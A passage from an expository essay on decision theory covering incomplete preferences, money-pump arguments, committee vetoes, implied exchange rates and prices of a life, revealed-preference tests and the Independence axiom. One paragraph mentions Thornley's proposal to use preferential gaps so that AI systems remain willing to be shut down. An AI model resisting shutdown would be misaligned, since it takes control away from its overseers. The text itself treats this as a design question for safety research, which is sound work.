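The policy is also less demanding than resolute choice often is. A job candidate with circular preferences who stuck to a plan would have to choose B over A-minus while preferring A-minus. The traveller only has to settle consistently a choice that their preferences leave open. Separability doesn't rule out this habit, since it implies only that choosing Austin less $1 would not be irrational. To find fault with a traveller who knows they have this habit, Gustafsson also needs the rule of precaution.

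Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. For Thornley's question, it may be enough that a designer could give a system the policy and that the system would lose nothing by following it. Gustafsson sees no reason why the principles behind his argument should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

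### Theorems about agents with gaps

A policy that works on two small trees might fail on a larger one or on one with chance events. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) provides proofs for a wide range of cases. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a loss that they merely permit.

The agents in these proofs may find some pairs of options incomparable, and their preferences need not be transitive. They only have to avoid loops with at least one strict preference, the kind that the souring and dominance arguments turned into strict cycles.

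Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first identifies which of the plans still open to it are acceptable. It may then pick any of these that was not worse than another plan at an earlier point. When the traveller holds Boston, keeping Boston and paying $1 for Austin are both acceptable. But paying $1 for Austin was worse than keeping Austin when the trading began, so the rule excludes it.

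Under certainty, an agent that follows this rule, even a naive one, never ends up with something worse than another outcome it could have planned for. With chance events, Petersen's proof for naive agents assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Agents that use backward induction don't need that restriction, but they do need the backward-looking part of the rule. Petersen shows that without it, an agent with preference gaps can still be open to a loss even if it uses backward induction.

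These theorems show that an agent can avoid loss without completing its preferences. They don't answer Gustafsson's objection, because the rule breaks ties according to what was available earlier.

Another worry is that, as the agent refuses more options, they might come to behave as if they satisfied Completeness and had no preferential gaps. After swapping Austin for Boston, for example, the traveller will always refuse Austin less $1, just as if they preferred Boston. This worry matters to Thornley, who has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that remain willing to be shut down.

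Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one. Both were permissible when it set out. This reply doesn't cover an agent that is unaware of some of the choices it will face. Petersen proves that, for such an agent, no gaps close as long as no new options appear. If new options do appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how far its behaviour can come to look complete.

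An observer who saw only one series of trades might never notice the difference, but it would show up in choices that followed no earlier trades. In those choices, a traveller with the gap would sometimes choose Boston over Austin and sometimes choose Austin less $1 over Boston, but would never choose Austin less $1 over Austin. No complete and transitive ranking permits this combination of choices.

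### Committees and markets

Preferential gaps are easy to find in groups. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth uses them to challenge the idea that a system which can't be exploited must be maximising a utility function. His main example is a financial market of utility-maximising traders, which he argues can't be exploited for free money but doesn't maximise any single utility function.

A committee of two shows why. John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), gives them these utilities:

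| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee will swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. The committee's choice between mushroom and anchovy therefore depends on its history, because it keeps whichever one it starts with.

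We can't treat these gaps as ties, because anchovy would then need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Yet nobody can pump the committee for money. Every swap it accepts makes both members better off, so no series of swaps can bring it back to a topping it has already given up.

Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) removes Completeness from the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann, a standard basis for expected utility when the probabilities are not given. A set of expected-utility functions, rather than a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when all the functions agree, as if each function were a committee member with a veto. An agent with gaps in its preferences need not contain several smaller agents, though. It might have gaps because it lacks information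 or hasn't had time to think.

### Completing preferences by contract

Wentworth later abandoned the view that such a committee wastes nothing. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the members can do better, by the committee's original preferences, if they agree in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

John and David could turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni by way of anchovy. John would allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, even though he prefers mushroom, and in return David would allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, even though he prefers anchovy. If the two kinds of swap happen equally often, the committee ends up with less mushroom, more pepperoni and the same amount of anchovy, which both members like.

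The difficulty is that one kind of swap may come up more often than the other. Suppose John and David share a pizza on sixty evenings. They start with mushroom on thirty of them and with anchovy on the other thirty. Someone offers them anchovy on ten of the mushroom evenings, and pepperoni on all thirty of the anchovy evenings. There are no other offers. The table gives the number of evenings they can expect to end with each topping, and each member's total utility:

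| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 120 | 90 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 20 | 10 | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| John gives up his veto, David has a 1/3 chance of giving up his | 20 | 30 | 10 | 130 | 100 |

David would reject a plain exchange of vetoes, because his total would fall from 120 to 110. Instead, John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw at the signing gives David a one-in-three chance of giving up his. Ten mushroom evenings then become anchovy evenings and, on average, ten anchovy evenings become pepperoni evenings. Each member's expected total rises by 10.

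Once the draw is over, the committee behaves as if it had a utility function. If David loses his veto, it ranks the three middle toppings in the order pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. If he keeps it, the committee ranks both pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom and never swaps pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Over these five toppings, this lack of preference between the two is no different from a tie.

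*Why Not Subagents?* generalises the argument to any system with strongly incomplete preferences, meaning that it prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. The committee's preferences among pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy have this pattern, and so do the traveller's among Austin, Austin less $1 and Boston. Such a system can randomly add a preference for the third option over the worse one, and a preference for the better option over the third. With suitable probabilities, it gets the third option exactly as often as before, the better option more often and the worse option less often. Only preferences without this pattern are stable, and a utility function can represent those. An individual agent could make the same change by binding itself in advance or by changing its own preferences.

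Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several problems. The members have to agree about which offers are likely. If David expected far more offers of pepperoni than John did, there might be no probabilities that both would accept. The members also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless some outside designer has arranged things that way. If they might accept a topping they dislike in order to swap it later, its value to them changes as time runs out or they learn what others will offer. They would then need to agree on a policy for the whole series of trades instead of a fixed ranking. Real contracts can also be expensive to negotiate and enforce, especially when members hide how much they want each option.

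*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* denies that gaps lead to dominated strategies. In the pizza example, the committee loses out because it judges each swap separately. An agent that compared whole plans could see that vetoing every swap for sixty evenings is worse for both members than accepting anchovy whenever it is offered and pepperoni on ten of the thirty occasions. It could follow that plan and keep all its preferential gaps, since other plans that favour John or David a little more would be equally permissible. The contract argument shows that an agent with gaps has to coordinate its choices across many trades. It establishes Completeness only for agents whose sole way to coordinate is to change the preferences they bring to each trade.

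## From single trades to consistent exchange rates

John and David's committee lost out because it judged each swap separately. A single agent that wants several things can make the same mistake. If the agent wastes nothing, its choices usually imply a rate at which it gives up one thing for another, even if it never compares the two directly or refuses to assign a value to one of them.

### Alice's fruit

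*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange and makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges | Apples per orange in this trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Alice ends up with three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges makes both trades worthwhile, because the first requires an orange to be worth at least four apples and the second requires it to be worth at most two.

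If Alice preferred the result of each trade to what she had before, her preferences also form a cycle. She prefers three oranges to her original fruit, two apples and two oranges to three oranges, and five apples and an orange to two of each. But she prefers her original fruit, which included more apples, to the five apples and an orange she has at the end.

Alice can avoid this cycle and still value an orange at different numbers of apples depending on what she holds. She may reasonably give up an orange for two apples when she has none, but refuse the same trade when she has eight. A consistent exchange rate is a stronger requirement, and it comes from dividing a limited resource among many uses.

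### What a hospital pays for a life

Yudkowsky uses an example from a psychology experiment published in 2000. A hospital administrator called Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry at Robert for even considering the question.

In Yudkowsky's version, Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible with it. The transplant saves one life. A $100,000 dialysis machine saves three lives, at about $33,000 each. Spending $10,000 on teaching nurses better hygiene saves an expected 100 lives, at $100 each.

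Suppose Robert funds one programme that saves a life per $1,000,000 at the margin, and could expand another that saves a life per $100,000. If he moves $1,000,000 from the first to the second, he loses one life and saves ten. He has no such improvement left only if some cutoff cost per life separates the programmes he funds from those he turns down. That cutoff is the price he implicitly puts on a life. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and has no options in between, any price between those two figures fits his choices.

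When Robert can spend any amount on each programme, calculus gives the price. Let bᵢ(xᵢ) be the number of lives that programme i saves if he spends xᵢ on it. He maximises the sum of the bᵢ(xᵢ), subject to the xᵢ adding up to his budget. At the best division, the last dollar has the same effect in every programme he funds:

b₁′(x₁) = b₂′(x₂) = … = λ

Otherwise he could save more lives by moving a dollar to the programme where it saves more. The common value λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the number of lives one more dollar would save, so the implied price of a life is 1/λ.

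Suppose two programmes save 32√x₁ and 24√x₂ lives, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts spent on them in millions of dollars. Their marginal benefits are 16/√x₁ and 12/√x₂ lives per million. If Robert has $100 million to spend, the marginal benefits are equal when he puts $64 million into the first programme and $36 million into the second. Each programme then saves two lives per extra million, which implies a price of $500,000 per life. He saves 400 lives, compared with about 396 if he splits the money equally.

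The average cost is only $250,000 per life, but the implied price is the cost of saving the last life. That price also depends on the budget. With $400 million, Robert would spend until saving one more life cost $1,000,000, although he would value lives exactly as before.

The argument needs four assumptions:

- More of each good is better. If apples were worthless to Alice, she would have lost nothing. The argument doesn't show that an agent must value any particular good or resource in the first place.
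- Resources are fungible, so that Robert can move a dollar from any programme to any other.
- Each option is small relative to the budget, or the agent can take part of it.
- The agent's tastes don't change between the choices.

### Options that come whole

Yudkowsky gives two cases in which Robert can't follow the price exactly. He may be unable to afford a programme that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, at only $2,000 per life. Or he may have $4 million left when the best remaining option saves 15 lives for $5 million. He then does better to save eight lives for $4 million, even though each life costs more.

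The price is still useful in such cases. Suppose Robert picks a value for λ and chooses the plan with the highest score, where the score is lives saved minus λ times the cost. No plan that costs the same or less can save more lives, because it would have scored higher. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* therefore calls the method "fail-safe", but warns that it may not find a solution to every problem. When Robert must fund each project fully or not at all, the best plan for his budget may not have the highest score at any value of λ. If he could fund projects in part, more plans would be possible, and *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* identifies the plans the method can reach as the corners of that larger set.

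### Weights for several goals

Robert might value some lives more than others. Yudkowsky imagines him moving $100,000 from a programme that saves eight old people to one that saves two children. He now saves six fewer people, so he is no longer maximising the number of lives saved. But if elsewhere he gives up one child's life to save two old people, he is trading as Alice did. If he made that second trade twice, he would give up the two children he had gained and save only four of the eight old people he had lost. Overall, he would save four fewer old people and no more children.

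Some organisations set exchange rates like these openly. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that it costs about $7,000 to avert the death of a child under five by distributing malaria nets. It uses "moral weights" to compare averting a death with other benefits, such as doubling someone's consumption.

That such weights exist for an agent that wastes nothing follows from a geometrical argument:

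1. Plot every result the agent could achieve as a point, with one axis for each good. Assume that this set is *convex*, meaning that if the agent can achieve two results, it can also achieve every mixture on the straight line between them.
2. Suppose that the agent's chosen result is undominated. Then no achievable point lies in the region where there is more of every good than in the chosen result.
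3. That region is convex too. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can be drawn between two convex sets that don't overlap. The boundary is a line when there are two goods, a plane when there are three and a hyperplane when there are more. Its slope gives a weight for each good, and the weights aren't all zero. No achievable point has a higher weighted total than any point in the region beyond.
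4. None of the weights is negative. The region beyond the boundary contains points with as much of any good as we like, so a negative weight would give some of them a lower total than the achievable points.
5. The chosen result lies on the edge of that region, so no achievable result has a higher weighted total.

The ratio between two weights is the agent's exchange rate between those goods. Several sets of weights may fit, just as several prices fitted Robert's choices, and a good may get a weight of zero. In the other direction, any result that maximises a weighted total with only positive weights is undominated. (The same geometry can yield probabilities if the "goods" are payoffs in different states of the world.)

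Convexity is essential. Suppose Alice can have ten apples, ten oranges, or four of each, written (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4). Neither alternative dominates (4,4), since each has less of one fruit. But if an apple has weight w₁ and an orange has weight w₂, both nonnegative, then (4,4) scores 4w₁ + 4w₂. To match both alternatives, it would have to score at least 10w₁ and at least 10w₂, and therefore at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is impossible unless both weights are zero.

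If Alice can take half of each of the first two options, she gets (5,5), which dominates (4,4). If she faces the choice twice, taking apples once and oranges once gives her ten of each, whereas choosing (4,4) both times gives her eight.

Tossing a coin between the first two options also yields (5,5) on average, but Alice would end up with ten of one fruit and none of the other. If she wants some of each, she may reasonably prefer four of each for certain. The coin toss supports a fixed exchange rate only if she judges options by their average amounts, which has not been established so far.

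If Alice faces the choice only once and picks (4,4), her preferences may still be orderly. She might rank baskets by multiplying the number of apples by the number of oranges, which gives 16 for (4,4) and zero for the others. This product is a utility function, though no fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges explains her choice.

### Recovering preferences from purchases

Economists often know only what a shopper bought and at what prices. If the shopper bought basket A when basket B cost no more, economists infer that the shopper found A at least as good as B. If B cost less, they infer that the shopper strictly preferred A, because the shopper could have bought B and added something to it with the money left over. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out any loop of these inferences that includes a strict preference.

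Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function ranks every purchased basket as the best the shopper could get for the money spent. Such a function can always be chosen to be continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, extra goods add less and less utility). *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls this remarkable, since GARP requires only that the shopper maximises some utility function and that a slightly better basket always exists close to any given one. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) concludes that purchase data can't be used to test the extra properties separately, and notes that a simple linear program can check whether the data satisfy GARP.

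The theorem also supplies a number for what money was worth to the shopper. If the shopper bought basket xₜ at prices pₜ, GARP holds exactly when there are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

where the last product is the difference in cost between the two baskets at prices pₜ. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains that Hal Varian interpreted Uₜ as the shopper's utility at purchase t and λₜ as the utility of an extra dollar at that point. Robert's λ was likewise the value of one more dollar, measured in lives.

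The (4,4) problem doesn't arise in Afriat's theorem, because the theorem assumes that shoppers can buy any quantity at the posted prices. The theorem's restriction to finite data matters, though. According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), Philip Reny showed in 2015 that GARP still guarantees a utility function when the data are infinite, but not one with all the same properties.

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) connects these results to money pumps. In its first example, restated here with fruit, a shopper buys one apple and two oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, then buys two apples and one orange after the prices are reversed. Each time, the shopper's basket costs $5 and the other would have cost $4. A trader could buy the cheaper basket each time, sell the shopper the more expensive one and make $2 overall. The shopper could have bought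 the same two baskets in the opposite order for $8 instead of $10.

Their second example is less serious. A shopper buys one unit of each of two goods at $1 each, and later two units of each at $2 each. A trader who each time sells the shopper the chosen basket and buys the other one at the same prices loses $2 in the first round and gains $4 in the second. Yet the purchases satisfy GARP, because the larger basket would have cost more than the shopper spent in the first round. The goods might be festive ones that the shopper wants more of during a holiday, even at a higher price.

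Lanier and colleagues show that GARP rules out only pumps in which the trader never loses money in any round. To rule out every pump, a shopper must act as if maximising a single, unchanging utility function minus spending, so that a dollar is always worth the same amount of utility. The festive shopper ranks baskets consistently but has no constant exchange rate between goods and money. This isn't irrational if the shopper's tastes change with the season.

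### Measuring the loss

GARP is a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't distinguish trivial violations from serious ones. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) measures a violation's severity by the money a trader could extract, as a share of what the shopper spent on the baskets involved. For the shopper who spent $10 and could have lost $2, this *money pump index* is 20%.

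They applied the index to supermarket records for 494 households in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the 104 weeks of records into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stockpiling. At least one GARP violation appeared in the records of 396 households. The average index was only about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food spending of $213. This is the amount a trader could have taken by exploiting the purchases, though no trader actually did so.

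Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the price records, because the researchers used shelf prices and households sometimes paid less with coupons. When the researchers allowed for errors as large as typical coupon discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were fully rational. But the test tends to miss real violations, and it assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in each period. The study therefore shows that the measured losses were small, but it doesn't establish that the households were consistent.

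Changing tastes are another possible explanation. If people want more ice cream in summer, comparing summer purchases with winter ones should reveal larger violations. Echenique and colleagues found no such pattern. The index averaged 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring. They suggest that price changes may have hidden any seasonal changes in taste.

It is also hard to say how large the index would be for someone clearly irrational. Random spending is evidently a poor model of irrationality. When the researchers simulated households that divided their spending at random, only three or four in 494 violated GARP, far fewer than in the real data.

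A household's index is an average over all the GARP-violating cycles in its purchases, which are hard to list. With 26 periods there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues examined only those with up to four purchases. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that finding the exact mean or median is computationally hard, and so impractical for large datasets.

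*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) estimates the average by sampling. The method puts a household's purchases in a random order and joins the ends of every run of consecutive purchases to form a cycle. It also forms a cycle from each pair of purchases that aren't next to each other in the order. For 26 periods, this gives 625 cycles per ordering. The method discards the cycles that don't violate GARP. Short cycles appear in more orderings than long ones, so it weights each cycle to correct for this. As the number of orderings grows, the weighted average approaches the exact mean.

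On the same supermarket data, Kader estimates an average index of 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from cycles of up to four purchases, so leaving out the longer cycles made almost no difference.

The average can also rise when a shopper becomes more consistent. Lanier and colleagues describe a shopper with four violations, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1, for an average of $1.50. A slight change to one purchase removes the two $1 violations, which raises the average to $2. They propose instead measuring the most that a trader could extract without losing money in any round. This measure can be computed with a linear program, and it is $2 both before and after the change.

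### Spending on saving lives

Robert would equalise the marginal cost of saving a life across his programmes, but countries do not. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, found large differences in cost per life saved among 57 programmes. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) compared 587 measures in the United States. The median cost was $42,000 per year of life saved, but some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

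Tammy Tengs and John Graham then asked what the country could gain by moving the money. Their 1996 study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, covered 185 measures with national data on costs and effects. Heinzerling (2002) reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that they found the same spending could save another 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion a year less.

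In a summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank, Tengs gives the results in years of life. The 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would save 1,230,000. (The possible saving of $31.1 billion exceeds total spending because some measures more than pay for themselves.)

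The country was neglecting many good options that it could afford, even though its existing spending averaged only about $36,000 per year of life. Under the best allocation of the same budget, the last measure funded would cost about $600,000 per year of life. Tengs gives the example of moving $45,000 from controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million per year of life, to screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, at $236. The newborns would gain 192 years of life in total, and the effect on workers at the plants would be negligible.

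Heinzerling mainly objects that much of the money to be moved wasn't being spent in the first place. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of them into effect. Yet Tengs testified that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as entirely unimplemented. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 environmental measures as at least partly in effect when no agency had required them. Tengs replied that, according to experts consulted for the study, some implementation might have happened anyway. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would voluntarily pay for such expensive controls. Tengs and Graham didn't respond to requests for their figures on each measure, so it is unclear how much of the estimate of 60,200 lives depends on this assumption.

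Even money that someone is spending may be hard to redirect, because no single administrator controls all of it the way Robert controls his whole budget. Heinzerling notes that less than 2% of the gains could come from reallocating resources within the Environmental Protection Agency's own programmes. Most of the rest would require shifting resources between institutions, such as from a factory's pollution controls to a hospital's screening programme.

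The study also counted only years of life. Pollution controls can prevent non-fatal illness and protect ecosystems too, as Tengs acknowledges. If people value those benefits, a programme with a high cost per year of life saved may not be wasteful. Showing that current spending is dominated would require a reallocation that saves more lives without giving up any of those other benefits.

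## Adding risk when the probabilities are known

Alice could still turn down a coin toss between ten apples and ten oranges in favor of four apples and four oranges for certain, because nothing so far requires her to value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Independence is the axiom that contributes most to this requirement. It requires that if she prefers one prospect to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportion.

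Many people have preferences that break this axiom. Suppose a contestant on a game show prefers:

- $1 million ($1M) for certain to a 90% chance of $5M;
- a 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $1M.

A contestant who doesn't win gets nothing. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky reports that most people make these choices, which he adapted from an example the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

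The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed before any prize is awarded. On heads the contestant gets nothing, and on tails they get the option they picked, either the sure million or the 90% chance of $5M. Independence requires the contestant to rank the two options the same way with or without the coin toss.

### Why no utility function fits

If the contestant maximised expected utility, their two preferences would mean:

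u($1M) > 0.9 u($5M) + 0.1 u($0)

0.45 u($5M) + 0.55 u($0) > 0.5 u($1M) + 0.5 u($0)

Subtracting 0.5 u($0) from both sides of the second line and doubling gives 0.9 u($5M) + 0.1 u($0) > u($1M), which contradicts the first line. So no utilities satisfy both lines, however quickly the value of extra money falls off.

Yudkowsky suggests asking whether the extra $4M would improve your life at least one ninth as much as the first $1M. If it would, you should choose the $5M option both times, and otherwise the $1M option both times.

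The contestant's preferences can still be perfectly orderly. Suppose they score each prospect by this rule:

score = w(chance of at least $1M) + 0.2 × w(chance of $5M), where w(p) = p/(2 − p)

The function w leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but shrinks every chance in between, so that 1/2 counts as 1/3.

| Prospect | Score |
|---|---|
| $1M for certain | 1.000 |
| 90% chance of $5M | 0.982 |
| 45% chance of $5M | 0.348 |
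| 50% chance of $1M | 0.333 |

These scores match both preferences. They rank every prospect made from the three outcomes, so Completeness and Transitivity hold. They change smoothly with the probabilities, so Continuity holds. A better chance of a better prize always raises the score. Only Independence fails. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory of this general kind as an account of rational choice.

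### How Independence makes probabilities count evenly

Suppose a second contestant obeys all four axioms and is indifferent between a sure $1M and a 92% chance of $5M. Continuity guarantees that there is some such percentage. By Independence, they can replace one with the other inside any larger gamble without making it better or worse. A 50% chance of $1M is therefore as good as a 50% chance of a 92% chance of $5M, which is a 46% chance of $5M. That is better than a 45% chance, so this contestant must choose the $1M both times. If the figure had been 85% instead of 92%, the 50% chance of $1M would have been worth only a 42.5% chance of $5M, and they would have chosen the gamble on $5M both times.

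The same replacement works for any prospect made from these prizes. A chance *a* of $5M together with a chance *b* of $1M is as good as a single chance of $5M equal to

a + 0.92b

This is expected utility, where winning $5M has utility 1, winning $1M has utility 0.92 and winning nothing has utility 0. It is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning $1M always adds 0.0092. Under the first contestant's scoring rule, raising the chance of $1M from 99% to 100% adds about 0.020, but raising it from 49% to 50% adds only about 0.009.

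### The two-penny switch

Yudkowsky uses a switch to turn the first contestant's preferences into a loss. The switch starts at the sure million, and its other setting gives the 90% chance of $5M. In one minute the host will toss a coin. On heads the contestant gets nothing, and on tails they get whatever the switch is set to.

The contestant has a 50% chance of $1M and would rather have a 45% chance of $5M, so they pay a penny to throw the switch. If the coin lands tails, they have a 90% chance of $5M but would rather have the sure million, so they pay another penny to throw the switch back. They have then paid two cents for the setting they started with. If the coin lands heads, they lose one cent. In either case, they would have done better to leave the switch alone.

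This money pump works on a naive contestant, who pays to switch to the 45% chance of $5M without considering that they will change their mind on tails. A contestant who uses backward induction foresees that they would pay to switch back and that the first penny would be wasted, so they leave the switch alone and lose nothing.

### Catching a contestant who looks ahead

The Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* gets around this by changing where the contestant starts. Let the switch begin at the 90% chance of $5M, so that before the toss the contestant has a 45% chance of $5M. The host makes up to two offers:

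1. Before the toss, the contestant can pay a penny to receive no further offers.
2. If the contestant refuses and the coin lands tails, they can exchange the 90% chance of $5M for the sure million, free of charge.

The contestant reasons backward. On tails they would take the sure million, so refusing the first offer leads to a 50% chance of $1M. Paying leads to a 45% chance of $5M, less a penny. They prefer the second prospect, so they pay.

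| | Heads (50%) | Tails, $5M ticket wins (45%) | Tails, $5M ticket loses (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| Pay the penny | −$0.01 | $5M − $0.01 | −$0.01 |
| Refuse, then exchange on tails | $0 | $1M | $1M |

A contestant who pays ends up a penny worse off in every column than if they had refused both offers. In effect, they are paying the host not to make an offer they could turn down.

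The argument uses the same premises as the Upfront Money Pump, so it doesn't require Completeness or Transitivity. But it relies heavily on decision-tree separability, which requires the contestant to choose after tails as if heads had never been possible, even though their preference for the 45% chance was about the whole gamble, including heads.

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) gives a version without any payment. The contestant again starts with the 90% chance and can exchange it if the coin lands tails. Before the toss they prefer the plan of not exchanging, but after tails they prefer to exchange. Whatever they do after tails, they go against what they prefer either before or after the toss. This version needs fewer premises but has less force against someone who sees nothing wrong with the change of preference,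 because the contestant never suffers a sure loss.

### Allais's original gambles

Allais's own example has a different structure. In dollars, the gambles are:

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Gambles 1 and 2 give the same prize in the last column, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Without that column, both choices are between a sure $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M. No utility function fits both preferences. But the Independence Money Pump requires someone to prefer either the sure $1M or the 10/11 chance when these are the only options, and people can have both of the original preferences without preferring either one.

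*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore uses another pump. Suppose a fair coin will give the contestant Gamble 3 on heads and Gamble 2 on tails. Before the toss, the host offers to leave the contestant alone for $1. If they refuse, the host will wait for the toss and then offer, for $2, to exchange Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 for Gamble 1. The contestant would accept either exchange.

If the contestant refuses the first offer, they therefore end up with an even chance of Gamble 4 or Gamble 1, less $2. Leaving aside the $2, that is a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. The contestant's original holding, an even chance of Gamble 3 or Gamble 2, gives the same chances. So the contestant can have these chances for $1 by accepting the first offer or for $2 by refusing it. They pay the $1, although they could have kept the original holding for free.

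This pump needs one extra premise, that the contestant prefers a prospect to another with the same probabilities in which every outcome is a dollar worse. Gustafsson points out that Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle than this. (He also uses the pump against common preferences about an urn whose contents are partly unknown, an example due to Daniel Ellsberg.)

### From weak to strong Independence

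The money pumps support some versions of Independence better than others. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and mixes each with Z in the same proportion.

- Under *weak Independence*, the agent doesn't prefer the mixture containing Y.
- Under *strong Independence*, the agent prefers the mixture containing X.

The weak version allows indifference or a preferential gap between the mixtures. A third contestant, for example, might prefer the sure million to the 90% chance of $5M but be indifferent between a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of $5M. This contestant violates only strong Independence. They have no reason to pay in the Independence Money Pump, because they are just as happy with the 50% chance of $1M they would get by refusing.

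Expected utility theory requires the strong version of Independence. Gustafsson proves this with a deliberately implausible example called Cancelling Utility Theory, which divides outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. The value of a prospect is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A sure good outcome is therefore worth 1 and a sure neutral outcome 0, so the good one is preferred. But mixing each half and half with a cancelling outcome makes both worth 0, and the preference becomes indifference. The theory satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and weak Independence, yet it isn't a form of expected utility theory.

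To rule out such ties, Gustafsson adds a stochastic dominance premise: making one possible outcome of a prospect worse, while leaving everything else the same, makes the whole prospect worse. The argument against the third contestant then runs as follows:

1. Their preference for the sure million survives a small charge. Suppose they also prefer $999,000 for certain to a 90% chance of $5M.
2. By stochastic dominance, they prefer a 50% chance of $1M to a 50% chance of $999,000.
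3. They are indifferent between a 45% chance of $5M and a 50% chance of $1M. By Transitivity, they therefore prefer the 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $999,000.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together violate weak Independence, so the pump works with $999,000 in place of the million.

If the third contestant had a preferential gap between the two mixtures instead of a tie, only Completeness would rule out the gap. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that this type of argument could establish Completeness, and his later book relies on the Precaution Money Pump to establish it. Anyone who finds that pump unconvincing can accept weak Independence and still reject expected utility.

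The stochastic dominance premise is a special case of strong Independence, in which Y is a soured version of X, but it is much easier to accept than the general axiom. Gustafsson gives the example of a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding travel money to the Freedonia trip makes the whole gamble better, and someone with Allais's preferences can agree, since the change makes no outcome worse. By contrast, replacing a sure $1M with a 90% chance of $5M leaves you better off if you win and worse off if you lose.

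Similar steps rule out being indifferent between X and Y but preferring one of the mixtures. This gives the two-way version of Independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, instead assumes that if L is worse than M and K is worse than N, then a mixture of L and K isn't better than a mixture of M and N with the same probabilities. Further premises about dominance then allow the difference between K and N to shrink to nothing, so that both mixtures share a part, as in Independence. This argument also relies on Completeness and Transitivity.

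### Hammond's argument from consistent plans

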